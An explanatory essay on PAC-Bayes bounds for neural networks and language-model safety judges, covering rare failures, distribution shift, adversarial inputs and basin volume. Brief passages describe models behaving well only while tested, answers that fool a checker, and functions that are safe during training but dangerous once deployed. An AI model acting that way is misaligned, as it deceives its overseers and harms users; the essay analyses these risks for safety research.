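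On BeaverTails the bounds are very close to the test errors. On Egida, which has fewer than 800 examples, they are about twice the test errors or more, but still below the error rate of guessing. The last column shows that ordinary LoRA made fewer errors on all four datasets, so anyone who wants a useful PAC-Bayes bound has to accept a less accurate judge.

Each bound covers one judge assessing answers from one fixed source. Changing the model that writes the answers, or its instructions, requires calculating the bound again with new examples.

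### Prompts

People can also adapt a language model by changing only its instructions. The hypothesis is then the text of the prompt, and its prior is the probability that the language model would write that text. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) tried this in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to recognise hate speech. They searched automatically for the prompt with the lowest bound, with only 150 to 300 labelled examples.

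The best result came from the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a bound of 46.8% and a test error of 11.2%. This required conditioning the prior on a sentence explaining that the text would be a prompt for classifying hate speech, which reduced the complexity term to 17.4 nats. A search for accuracy alone produced a much longer prompt about prejudice towards specific groups. Its training error was lower, at 8.7% against 13.1%, but its complexity term was 83.3 nats and its bound was 163%. The longer prompt's test error was slightly higher, at 14.1%, although the difference is within the margin of error.

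Madras and colleagues acknowledge that a bound of 46.8% is probably too high to be useful. With so few examples, even a short question in plain English raises the bound substantially.

### Networks that nobody has modified

All the results so far require a special kind of network or update. Bazinet and colleagues wanted a bound for a network that somebody has trained in the usual way. They train a second network, the surrogate, for which a good bound is available, and then compare the two networks' answers on inputs that neither has seen. Whenever the original network is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree. Therefore

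error of the original ≤ error of the surrogate + rate of disagreement.

Measuring disagreement doesn't require correct answers, so unlabelled inputs are enough. A standard test-set formula turns the observed rate into an upper limit.

Their original network for MNIST, this time with all ten digits as separate classes, had a test error of 0.5%. The upper bound on that error was 3.45% with a compressed surrogate and 4.83% with a noisy one. The CIFAR-10 network had a test error of 5.84%, and its bounds were 35.06% with the compressed surrogate and 28.13% with the noisy one. About half of the 28.13% came from the surrogate's own bound of 14.04%, and the rest came from disagreement between the surrogate and the original network. These bounds are loose, but the alternatives for unmodified networks are far looser. One earlier method gave about 87% on MNIST and 91% on CIFAR-10, and another, based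 on the sizes of the weights, gave hundreds of millions of percent.

The surrogates got most of their ability from data that weren't used to calculate the bound. For the noisy CIFAR-10 surrogate, Bazinet and colleagues trained an ordinary network on 60% or 70% of the training set, used it as the centre of the prior, and calculated the bound on the remaining examples. The KL divergence was only 1.62 nats, so the final noisy network hardly differed from the prior, and the remaining examples in effect served as a test set. For the compressed CIFAR-10 surrogate, the best bound likewise came from an update so small that it barely improved the network, if at all.

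The tightest bounds in the study, 1.79% on MNIST and 17.36% on CIFAR-10, are just test-set bounds, because they came from surrogates trained on a random subset of the examples and tested on the rest.

### Why not use a held-out test?

A developer can instead use a test-set bound, which needs no compression, noise or surrogate. It applies to the model the developer intends to use, and the model's size does not affect the bound.

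The advantage is large in nearly all of the studies above. Bazinet and colleagues set aside about 10,800 MNIST images to measure disagreement. If they had used the labels of those images and the original network had misclassified 0.5% of them, the limit on its error rate would have been about 0.7% at 99% confidence. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for fresh problems, without the term for the length of the update. With 4,096 fresh problems and 64 answers to each, the guaranteed accuracy would be 2.4 points below the measured accuracy, compared with 11 points for the mathematics student. The developer could also test the teacher directly and avoid the accuracy lost in making the student, which was 6 to 11 points in three of the four domains.

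The usual reply, which Langford also gives, is that PAC-Bayes needs no held-out data, so it should help most when labels are scarce. Lamb and colleagues tested this by holding out between 0.1% and 50% of their training data. When they held out very little, the PAC-Bayes bounds were tighter, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida. But the held-out bounds became tighter when they held out around 10% of the data on Egida and OpenAI Moderation, and around 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two kinds of bound stayed within 3 percentage points of each other.

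Holding out 10% of Egida means setting aside about 79 examples. Lamb and colleagues describe this as a substantial share of a small data set, and losing it could make the judge somewhat worse. But a held-out test also works for ordinary LoRA. If an ordinary judge trained on the other 713 examples got 7 of the 79 wrong, which is close to the error rates in the table, the limit would be about 19%, compared with 36% for the best PAC-Bayes limit on Egida. The data set would have to be much smaller for the PAC-Bayes bound to be the better choice here.

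PAC-Bayes bounds also remain valid when somebody picks the best of many models after seeing the results, while a simple test-set bound assumes that the model was chosen beforehand. A small correction makes the test-set bound cover this case too. Testing a thousand models on the same held-out examples and dividing δ equally among them adds ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, to the complexity term. By comparison, even the 80-bit judge adds 55 nats to the complexity term of a PAC-Bayes bound.

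A stronger reply is that a PAC-Bayes bound can help explain why a network does well on new data, whereas a test only records that it does. Lamb and colleagues point out that two updates with the same held-out error get the same test-set bound, even if one has a thousand bits and the other a million. Zhu and colleagues' result gives a reason to expect success on new problems, because an update of a few thousand bits fits hundreds of thousands of problems too well for luck to be a plausible cause. Dziugaite and Roy had a similar aim. Their working hypothesis was that SGD finds good solutions only when a relatively large volume of nearly equally good solutions surrounds them, and they tried to map that volume with their bell curves.

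So far the bounds only partly explain why networks work on new examples. Dziugaite and Roy say they can't entirely account for how well their networks do, since a bound of 16% explains most of the gap between guessing and the networks' 3% error, but not all of it. Lamb and colleagues found that shorter updates almost always had tighter bounds, but that follows largely from the formula, which contains the length of the update. Their ordinary LoRA judges had the longest descriptions and the worst possible bounds but the lowest test errors, so the number of bits in the updates doesn't capture what makes those judges work on new examples.

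## What does a bound on average error say about rare or unfamiliar situations?

A PAC-Bayes bound or a held-out test gives an upper limit on a network's average error on inputs like those used to calculate it. Even if that limit exactly matches the true average error, the network can fail every time on a rare type of input. The limit also loosens when the mix of inputs changes, and it covers only the errors that somebody has scored.

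### Failures too rare to notice

The network with the 1,000-bit description had an error limit of 1.17% after getting all 60,000 training examples right. If one input in a million is of some special type, and the network gets every such input wrong, these failures add 0.0001 percentage points to its error rate, which is compatible with the bound. The training examples probably won't reveal the failures, because the probability that 60,000 independent examples include no input of this type is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^60,000, or about 94%.

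To show with confidence 1 − δ that a failure rate is below p, a tester needs n trials without an error, where (1 − p)^n ≤ δ. At 99% confidence, that means 4,603 trials for a rate of one in a thousand and about 4.6 million for one in a million. If one trial fails, the one-in-a-million test needs about 6.6 million trials. A bound calculated from training examples needs far more, because it also has to account for the length of the network's description. For the 1,000-bit network, the kl form gives a limit of one in a million only after about 709 million error-free examples. The largest data set in the reinforcement-learning study had 2.5 million examples.

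Rare failures matter when a model has many users, because a model that answers a billion requests will receive a one-in-a-million type of request about 1,000 times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from smaller tests. For each query, they estimated the probability that it would produce an unwanted behaviour, such as help with making a dangerous chemical. The highest probability they found grew in a regular way as they tried more queries, and they extrapolated that trend to up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested. Their forecasts were useful but depend on the trend continuing, which no theorem guarantees.

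A tester who knows the special type of input needs far fewer trials. If 459 trials on inputs of that type produce no errors, the failure rate within it is at most 1%, at 99% confidence. But somebody has to think of the type first, and the appeal of weighing all solutions at once was that it would cover failures nobody had thought of.

Another shortcut is to search for failures deliberately, which testers call red-teaming. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test that finds no failures should change a tester's beliefs. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model gives harmful answers to one prompt in 100 or to one in 200. After 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests) with no harmful answer, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are one in 1,000 and one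 in 2,000, it falls only to 44%.

A red-teaming campaign can be much more informative than a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign has a 90% chance of success against an unsafe model and a 10% chance against a safe one. One unsuccessful campaign is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts would be for a failure rate of one in 2,000 over one in 1,000. But nobody knows these chances for a real campaign. They also depend on the model, because a model that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over.

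*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that methods that search for extreme failures don't show how common those failures are, and that simulating ordinary use becomes imprecise when events are rare enough. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) builds a deliberately unsafe version of a model and uses it to estimate how often the original would give harmful answers to a fixed set of prompts. This takes less sampling than waiting for the original model to fail, but it doesn't estimate how often users will send such prompts. It also relies on another language model to recognise harmful answers, and that model could miss harm produced by a sufficiently capable misaligned model.

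### Changes in the mix of inputs

All of these calculations assume that the inputs in deployment come from the same distribution as the inputs in the test. Let S(x) be the probability of input x in training and T(x) its probability in deployment, and suppose that no input becomes more than r times as common. Let e(x) be 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. Then

error in deployment = Σ T(x) · e(x) = Σ S(x) · (T(x)/S(x)) · e(x) ≤ r · error in training distribution.

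With r = 10, a limit of 1.17% becomes 11.7%. Once r passes 85, the limit is above 100% and promises nothing.

The factor r can't be improved without further information, as the addition example shows. For the accountant who adds only numbers of 9,900 or above, such pairs become 10,000 times as common, and the faulty function's error rate rises by the same factor, from one in 10,000 to 100%. If T gives some probability to inputs that S never produces, r is infinite. The guarantee then lapses for those inputs. (An input that is merely missing from the training sample is still covered, as part of the average, if S could have produced it.)

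The field of domain adaptation studies how to learn from one distribution, the source, for use on another, the target. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, found a way to apply the factor r to only part of the error. They considered networks that choose between two answers. Draw two networks independently from Q. Let d be the probability that they disagree, and e the probability that both are wrong. Since exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, the average error of Q is d/2 + e. As with the surrogate networks, unlabelled inputs are enough to measure disagreement, so d can come directly from deployment. Only e has to come from the source, which gives

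average error in deployment ≤ d_T/2 + r · e_S + η.

The last term, η, covers inputs that the source never produces. Suppose that r is 10, η is zero, and Q has an average error of 1.2% on the source, which is half of a 2% disagreement plus a joint error of 0.2%. Multiplying the whole error by r gives a limit of 12%. If the networks disagree on 6% of deployment inputs, the new limit is 5%, which is half the disagreement (3%) plus r times the joint error (2%).

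The improvement depends on the networks in Q making different mistakes. If they all share one fault, such as one that training produces every time, they never disagree about it, so the joint error is the full 1.2% and the limit is again 12%. Calculating the bound from samples also loosens it, because the divergence for a pair of networks is twice the divergence for one, and r multiplies part of this complexity term as well. A more general version of the theorem replaces the maximum ratio with an average over the source, which helps when only a few inputs become much more common.

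The term η is the probability that a deployment case falls outside the source, multiplied by the worst error rate that any candidate network could have on such cases. If 5% of deployment cases are new, η can be as high as 5 percentage points. A case is an input together with its correct answer, so an old input whose correct answer has changed also counts as new. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that nobody can estimate η without labels from the target. Germain and colleagues assume that η is small, and they tune r as a setting in the learning method they derive from the theorem. That is reasonable for training a classifier, but a guarantee for deployment would need actual values for η and r.

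Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, train a network to estimate the ratios T(x)/S(x) from examples of both distributions, then weight each training example by its estimated ratio. Their PAC-Bayes bound applies to the weighted error and remains valid when checked repeatedly as data arrive. It assumes that the source covers the whole target and that the correct answer for each input stays the same. Errors in the estimated ratios create a bias that more labelled examples can't remove. In one of their experimental cases, the bound held less often than guaranteed, and the failures varied with the size of a change in label frequencies. The method assumes that label frequencies don't change beyond what the inputs explain.

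Weighting also can't add information about inputs that hardly appear in the sample. Among 60,000 random pairs of four-digit numbers, about six will have both numbers at 9,900 or above. Even if the network gets all six right, a test-set bound can only show, with 99% confidence, that its error rate for the accountant is at most 54%.

Zhu and colleagues take a simpler approach for their reasoning models. Their theorem for fresh problems also works when the problems come from a new distribution, as long as there is a set of those problems that weren't used to choose the model and a program that can check the answers. With 1,000 such problems and 64 answers to each, the guaranteed accuracy is 4.8 points below the measured accuracy, at 95% confidence. This is an ordinary test on the new distribution, so the training data contribute nothing to the guarantee. Their bounds don't apply to a new distribution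 without labelled examples from it. They also don't cover environments that change over time, such as live online tools, which many AI agents now use.

### Inputs that an adversary chooses

An adversary can cause a much larger shift in the inputs than ordinary use does, by choosing inputs that the network gets wrong. Changes to an image that are often too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give a different answer. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024) calculated PAC-Bayes bounds on the share of new images for which an adversary could cause an error by changing the image by less than a distance R.

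Checking every possible change to an image is impossible, so they used a technique called randomised smoothing. The classifier adds bell-curve noise to the image many times and chooses the most frequent answer. If that answer is frequent enough, a theorem guarantees that no change shorter than R can alter it. In their calculation, the answer's probability p under the noise must satisfy

Φ⁻¹(p) ≥ R/σ,

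where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the guarantee covers changes up to a length of about 1.16. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an adversary could spend this on changing each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by about 2% of the range.

Mustafa and colleagues counted an image as an error if the classifier got it wrong or if the answer did not meet this condition. This loss is still between 0 and 1, so the kl form applies to it. They obtained non-vacuous bounds for a network with about 4.8 million weights on MNIST and one with about 41 million on CIFAR-10, and the bounds were only slightly above the same error measured on held-out images. They had to learn the prior from data. On CIFAR-10, training with a prior fixed in advance produced networks no better than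 guessing.

Unlike the domain-adaptation bounds, this guarantee covers some inputs that the training distribution never produces. But those inputs must be very close to ordinary images, and the guarantee applies to networks with noise added to both their weights and their inputs. A photograph of a familiar object in an unfamiliar place can differ from every training image by far more than R. For a language model, it is hard even to define a distance that separates a harmless rewording from a request with a different meaning.

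### The error that somebody scored

A bound applies only to the loss it was computed for. In the programming experiment by Zhu and colleagues, a program counts as correct if it passes the tests supplied with the task, even if it has a bug that none of them catches. The guarantee is therefore about passing such tests. Similarly, Lamb and colleagues' bounds for safety judges limit disagreement with the labels in a data set, including any wrong labels.

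If both the score and the intended standard are pass or fail, the same argument that linked a network to its surrogate gives

intended error ≤ scored error + g,

where g is the share of cases in which the score and the intended standard give different verdicts on the network's answer. Someone could estimate g by having experts examine a random sample of answers closely. But g belongs to a particular network, because an answer that fools the checker matters only if the network gives it. Training that rewards high scores can find such answers, so an estimate of g from an earlier version of the network may be too low for the current one.

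Collecting more feedback doesn't necessarily close the gap. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats human feedback as a channel that carries a limited amount of information about what people want. Suppose there are M equally likely intentions, each requiring a different response, and the feedback conveys at most C bits about which one is correct. A standard result called Fano's inequality then gives

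intended error ≥ 1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M.

With 1,024 possible intentions and 4 bits of feedback, the error is at least 1 − 5/10, or 50%, however many other cases the system has learned from. Cao pairs this lower limit with a PAC-Bayes upper limit, which applies to the intended error only if the scored loss suitably matches that error. The lower limit assumes that the intention changes from case to case and that the system gets one piece of feedback about each. When many people's labels concern the same lasting intention, such as not helping with weapons, their information can add up, which makes the limit less restrictive.

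### Sampling requirements as well as examples

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes representing an intention by many specific requirements instead of one score. In one example, a self-driving car learns to imitate human drivers. Model A predicts ordinary driving on wide roads slightly better than model B but responds worse to rare hazards. Hazards contribute so little to the average imitation score that A can get the better score even though it is far more dangerous.

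In their framework, Aligned-PAC learning, a requirement consists of a loss function ℓ, a distribution D over examples and a threshold τ for acceptable loss. The aim is to find a network h that minimises

Pr[ E_D[ℓ(h, x)] > τ ],

the probability that the network violates a requirement drawn at random from a distribution over requirements. Doing better than the threshold on one requirement earns nothing, so smoother driving on wide roads can't make up for hitting pedestrians. The hazard requirement has its own distribution of examples, made up of hazards, and its weight doesn't depend on how often they occur on the road. This deals with rare situations that somebody has thought to include.

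The framework can also check whether success on the training requirements extends to others. The score for each requirement is the square of the amount by which the average loss exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define the misalignment gap as the average score over the whole distribution of requirements minus the average over the training requirements. To estimate this gap to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, their simplest method draws 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² fresh requirements, with 1/ε examples for each, and uses the same number of examples for the training requirements. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this means 19,173 fresh requirements and about 767,000 examples in total.

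A better method assesses most requirements with only a few examples each and uses large samples for a small number of them. This reduces the total number of examples to the order of 1/ε², but the method still needs on the order of 1/ε² fresh requirements. There is a proof that no method can do better in general, apart from constant factors. Because the scores are squares, even ε = 0.05 is fairly coarse. On a loss scale from 0 to 1, a network that exceeded every threshold by 0.2 would have an average score of only 0.04.

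A pass-or-fail check needs much less. The tester draws 185 requirements and 35 fresh examples for each, and accepts the network only if its average loss on each set of examples meets that requirement's threshold. If the network exceeded the threshold by more than 0.1 on requirements that carry over 5% of the total weight, it would have at most a 1% chance of passing. Writing 185 requirements is a lot of work, but feasible.

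The network has to be fixed before the check. If developers use the results to choose or improve the network, they need fresh requirements to validate the new version. The theorems also don't establish how many requirements training must include before a network will satisfy requirements it wasn't trained on, a question Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open.

The guarantees also assume that the distribution over requirements represents what people want, and rarity and shift are problems for requirements too. A kind of requirement with a weight of one in a thousand has an 83% chance of being absent from a sample of 185. One that nobody has thought of has no weight, so a network can violate it completely and still pass. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements and search for missing ones, but they warn that it might have the same blind spots as the network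 it helps to check.

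## What does the total volume of well-fitting solutions guarantee?

If random weights have a large enough chance of fitting the training data, most of the weight settings that fit also have a low average error on new inputs of the same kind. The bound depends only on the total prior volume of the settings that fit, so nobody has to identify any of them to apply it. But the same total volume can contain very different mixtures of networks that agree on the training data and differ on other inputs.

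### The price of a whole set

Let A be any set of functions whose prior volume P(A) is above zero, and let Q be the prior restricted to A. Then Q(f) = P(f)/P(A) for every f in A and zero for all other functions, so

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(f) · ln(Q(f)/P(f)) = Σ Q(f) · ln(1/P(A)) = ln(1/P(A)).

The last step works because the values of Q(f) add up to 1. Since Q may depend on the training data, A can be the set of all consistent functions.

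The network with the 1,000-bit description had an error limit of 1.17%. If 2^200 different functions with descriptions of that length fit the same 60,000 examples, their total prior volume is 2^−800. The KL divergence for a random draw from the whole set is then 555 nats instead of 693, and the limit on the average error is 0.94%.

Rescaling a network doesn't affect this penalty, because A contains either all of its rescaled copies or none of them. P(A) is therefore the same whether we measure it over functions or over weight settings.

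A short calculation shows why a large total volume is good news. Call a network bad if its true error is above ε. A bad network gets n independent examples right with probability below (1 − ε)^n. Averaged over training samples, the bad networks that fit perfectly therefore have a total prior volume of at most (1 − ε)^n. By Markov's inequality, their volume exceeds 1/δ times this amount with probability at most δ. If all the networks that fit have total volume V, the bad ones make up a share of at most

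(1 − ε)^n / (δV).

For 10,000 examples and ε = 1%, (1 − ε)^n is about e^−100.5. If V is e^−90 and δ is 0.01, networks that have a true error above 1% and fit the examples by luck make up at most 0.3% of the fitting volume.

### Estimating the volume with a Gaussian process

When A is the set of consistent functions, P(A) is the probability that a network with random weights gives the right label for every training input. Statisticians call this the marginal likelihood of the data. Valle Pérez and colleagues put it into a slightly older version of the kl form, for problems with two labels and no training errors:

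−ln(1 − E_Q[R]) ≤ (ln(1/P(A)) + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1).

P(A) is far too small to estimate by drawing random networks and counting how many fit. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead used the known result that, when a network's weights are random, its outputs for any fixed set of inputs approach a joint bell curve as the layers get wider. In that limit the random network is a Gaussian process, and the architecture determines how strongly its outputs for two different images vary together. P(A) is then the probability that a draw from a 10,000-dimensional bell curve, with one dimension for each training image, has the right sign in every dimension. This probability has no simple formula, so they estimated it with a standard approximation called expectation propagation.

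They trained networks on 10,000 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). They merged each collection's ten categories into two groups of five, so guessing would be wrong about half the time. One network was fully connected and the other was convolutional, which applies the same small filters all over the image.

| Data | Network | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
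| MNIST | Convolutional | 2.3% | 13.4% |
| MNIST | Fully connected | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional | 7.1% | 17.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 32.0% | 48.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The bounds put the three collections in the right order of difficulty, but on CIFAR-10 they are no better than guessing or barely better.

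The 13.4% bound for MNIST corresponds to a prior volume of roughly 10^−620, which is far larger than the volume for random labels. There are 2^10,000 ways to label 10,000 images with two labels, and their prior volumes add up to 1, so the average volume per labelling is 2^−10,000, or about 10^−3,010. That volume gives a bound of about 50%, which is the expected error rate on labels that nobody can predict. When Valle Pérez and colleagues randomised a growing share of the labels, the estimated volume fell by many orders of magnitude and the bound rose along with the test error. The networks fitted every training label throughout, so the rise in test error could not have been detected from training error alone.

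The bounds are far above the test errors partly because the marginal likelihood is the probability of the first label, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The bound therefore averages over all the training examples, including the early ones, when the posterior still made many mistakes. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) shows that if the error falls in proportion to n^−α, with α between 0 and 1, the bound eventually settles at a constant multiple of the error. Under favourable conditions the multiple is 1/(1 − α), so a bound of twice the true error would be normal for α = 1/2.

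The theorem is exact, but it has to be applied to estimated volumes. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared the Gaussian process with ten million random networks on sets of ten MNIST images, and the two agreed very well. Nobody can repeat that check with 10,000 images. On sets of 1,000 inputs, expectation propagation and a cruder method gave logarithms of the volume that differed by less than about 10%. An error of that size would move the MNIST bound by about 1.2 percentage points. Expectation propagation also seemed to overestimate probabilities, which would make the bounds too low. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* extends the tests to 19 architectures and five collections of images and finds similar trends, but acknowledges that there is no rigorous limit on the approximation errors.

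The compressed-network bounds discussed earlier don't estimate this total. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) finds only a limited connection between the best PAC-Bayes bounds for deep networks and the marginal likelihood.

### One network from the Gibbs posterior

The guarantee for a single network drawn from Q is only slightly weaker than the guarantee for the average over Q. The single-network bound mentioned earlier replaces KL(Q‖P) with ln(Q(h)/P(h)). When Q is the prior restricted to A, both terms equal ln(1/P(A)) for every network h in A.

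Many loss functions never reach exactly zero, though, so the set of perfect solutions may be empty. Maurer (2025), in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, proved a version for the Gibbs posterior, which gives a network more weight the lower its training loss is. Let V(t) be the prior volume of all networks with a training loss of at most t, on a scale from 0 to 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample and the draw of h,

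kl(r(h)‖R(h)) ≤ (βs + ln(1/V(r(h) + s)) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n,

where s can be whatever number makes the right-hand side smallest. The gap between training loss and true loss shrinks as the total volume of networks with similar or lower training loss grows.

The volume term follows from the definition of the Gibbs posterior, Q(h)/P(h) = exp(−βr(h))/Z, where Z is the average of exp(−β · training loss) over the prior. Networks with training loss up to r(h) + s contribute at least exp(−β(r(h) + s)) · V(r(h) + s) to Z, so ln(Q(h)/P(h)) is at most βs + ln(1/V(r(h) + s)).

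Because Z is an average over the whole prior, every basin of low-loss networks adds to it, including those far from the network that was drawn. If there are a thousand equally large basins instead of one, the volume term falls by ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Maurer calls this a "cooperative phenomenon". The bound therefore doesn't depend on the width of the drawn network's own basin, and two networks with the same training loss get the same limit even if one is in a very narrow basin. The guarantee still holds because the Gibbs posterior seldom draws from narrow basins.

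Setting s = 1 makes V equal to 1 and leaves a penalty of β nats for any data. The resulting guarantee is useful only when β is well below n. Guaranteeing a gap of 1% from 10,000 examples would require a β of about 100, which favours low loss so weakly that the training error would be very large. For larger β, the guarantee depends on the volume.

Maurer works through an example based on MNIST, with 10,000 examples, a test error near 1% and β = 100,000. The best s is then about 0.001, and the networks with a training loss below that need a prior volume of about e^−100, or 4 × 10^−44. (These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates and, taken literally, give a limit of about 2%.) A prior can meet this requirement even if it puts almost all its weight on useless networks. But finding one of the good networks by random draws would take about 3 × 10^43 attempts, or nearly 10^27 years at a billion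 a second. Maurer concludes that the bound seems impossible to compute, even though it depends only on the training data.

In a follow-up paper, *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025) avoid the random draws by using an identity from statistical physics. The identity states that ln(1/Z) is the area under the curve of average training loss as β rises from zero to its final value. They sample networks at a series of values of β and add up the losses to estimate this area. If the average loss were 0.1 until β reached 1,000 and zero after that, the area would be 100 nats, which corresponds to a volume of e^−100. A large network still ends up fitting random labels, but its loss falls more slowly as β rises, so the area is larger and the bound is weaker.

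On the full MNIST training set with all ten digits, this method gave an error bound of 24.7% for a fully connected network with a test error of 3.4%, and 20.3% for a convolutional one with a test error of 1.8%. These bounds aren't rigorous, because the sampling method, a form of SGD with added noise, only approximates the Gibbs posterior, and a proof would need impractically small steps. Maurer and colleagues therefore calibrate the area by training the same network on random labels, for which they know the true error. They find the scaling factor that makes the bound just cover that error, then apply it to the real labels. In two experiments with 8,000 images and two classes, the factors were 0.77 and 0.89, so calibration made the bounds tighter. The bounds held in every case they tried, but depend on sampling errors affecting real and random labels in the same proportion.

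*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives a reason why the volume of good solutions need not become hopelessly small in very large networks. Its bound on the average loss of the Gibbs posterior contains a term that grows like λ · ln n, where λ describes how quickly the volume shrinks as the allowed loss approaches the minimum. For ReLU networks, λ is at most half the number of weights in the smallest network that computes the true function. If 200 weights are enough for that, λ is at most 100, even when the trained network has millions. The bound assumes realizability, and it contains another term that doesn't grow with n, but the paper gives no value for this term for neural networks.

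### How the volume is divided

For most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best possible guarantee depends only on how much prior volume there is at each level of training error. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) proved this in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* and calculated how much volume a given guarantee requires. To guarantee an error of 1.5% from 60,000 examples with Catoni's bound, at 96.5% confidence, the prior must put at least 5.3 × 10^−12 of its volume on networks with a training error below about 1.65%. The kl form requires much less volume, and about 10^−390 is enough if the networks make no training errors.

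These bounds therefore don't depend on any difference between networks with the same training error. In the four-function example, the wanted function C and the misaligned function D had a combined prior volume of 1/4. Any bound based on that total would be the same even if D made up nearly all of it.

A bound on average error limits D's share of the posterior if D often fails on ordinary inputs. For example, if the average error is at most 1% and D gets half of these inputs wrong, D can have at most 2% of the posterior. But if D fails only on rare or unfamiliar inputs, it could still have the whole posterior.

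*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) describes a case of this kind. Some condition holds throughout training and stops holding once people use the system. The functions "safe" and "safe while the condition holds, dangerous otherwise" fit the training data equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same under the Bayesian posterior as under the prior. If the prior made the first function 1,000 times as probable as the second, it will still be 1,000 times as probable after ten billion training examples.

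The split also depends much more than the bound does on which solutions training tends to find. Suppose SGD found some consistent functions up to a million times as often as sampling from the restricted prior would. This would add at most ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, to the KL divergence. With 10,000 examples, that would raise the limit on average error by at most 0.14 percentage points. The same factor could raise the probability of a misaligned function from one in a million to near certainty.

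## Can the volume of a basin be measured?

Researchers can estimate the volume of a trained network's basin, the connected region of weight space around it in which loss or behaviour stays nearly the same. For large networks, however, the estimate is in effect only a lower limit, which may be below the true volume by millions of orders of magnitude. Researchers want such estimates because the total volume of well-fitting networks doesn't show how much of it belongs to wanted functions and how much to misaligned ones. To find out, they have to measure parts of the total, and a basin is an obvious part to start with.

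### Volume from curvature

The simplest estimate treats the loss around a trained network as a bowl. Hebbar (2022), in *Hessian and Basin volume*, starts with a network at the bottom of the bowl, with a loss of zero. Moving a distance x in one of the bowl's main directions raises the loss to ½λx², where λ is the curvature in that direction. The loss reaches a threshold T at x = √(2T/λ). With n weights there are n such directions at right angles to one another, and the region below the threshold is an ellipsoid, a ball stretched by different amounts along its axes. Its volume is

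V = Bₙ · (2T)^(n/2) / √(λ₁ · λ₂ · … · λₙ),

where Bₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. The curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and their product is its determinant. With two weights, curvatures of 1 and 100 and a threshold of 0.5, the radii are 1 and 0.1 and the area is about 0.31.

Many measures of flatness use the sum of the curvatures (the trace of the Hessian) instead of their product, because the sum is much easier to estimate. Hebbar objects that large curvatures dominate the sum, while small ones matter just as much for volume. If the curvatures in the example change from 100 and 1 to 100 and 0.01, the sum only falls from 101 to 100.01, but the area becomes ten times as large.

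The formula fails if any curvature is zero, and in networks with more weights than training examples that is the normal case. In *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (2022), Hebbar explains why for networks that output a single number. Keeping the output on one training example fixed normally removes one direction of free movement. A network with 10,000 weights and 1,000 examples therefore has at least 9,000 directions left in which its training outputs stay the same. These directions often go on forever, so the basin really can be infinite. If a network has three weights and its loss is x₁² + x₂², the third weight makes no difference and the low-loss region is an endless cylinder. (Zero curvature doesn't always mean this. The curve x⁴ has no curvature at its lowest point, but it rises eventually.)

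Hebbar suggested comparing basins by their number of free directions instead of their volume. A commenter on the post replied that this count follows from a standard theorem about smooth functions and uses nothing specific to neural networks, so it was unlikely to reveal much about deep learning. In Hebbar's experiments, on networks with about 20 weights and four training examples, the number of free directions was a poor predictor of which solution training would find.

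Another fix is to leave out the zero curvatures and multiply the rest. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) does this to measure volume apart from the directions of symmetry. When a reader proposed it for basins in general, Hebbar answered that leaving out a direction in effect replaces its infinite width with 1, an arbitrary number that depends on the scale of the weights. Hebbar prefers to add a constant to every curvature. The constant is the strength of weight decay, a pull towards zero that many training methods apply to the weights, plus roughly 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the initial weights. A flat direction then gets a finite width that grows with σ, because volume far outside the range of the initial weights hardly matters if training never goes there. This roughly measures prior volume instead of ordinary volume.

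### Volume from random directions

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, used a method that doesn't assume a bowl. Starting from the trained weights, they moved in a straight line in a random direction until the loss passed 0.1, and recorded the distance r. They repeated this for 3,000 directions. A narrow slice of a flat region has an area proportional to r², and in n dimensions the corresponding volume is proportional to rⁿ. Averaging over all directions gives

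V = Bₙ · E[rⁿ].

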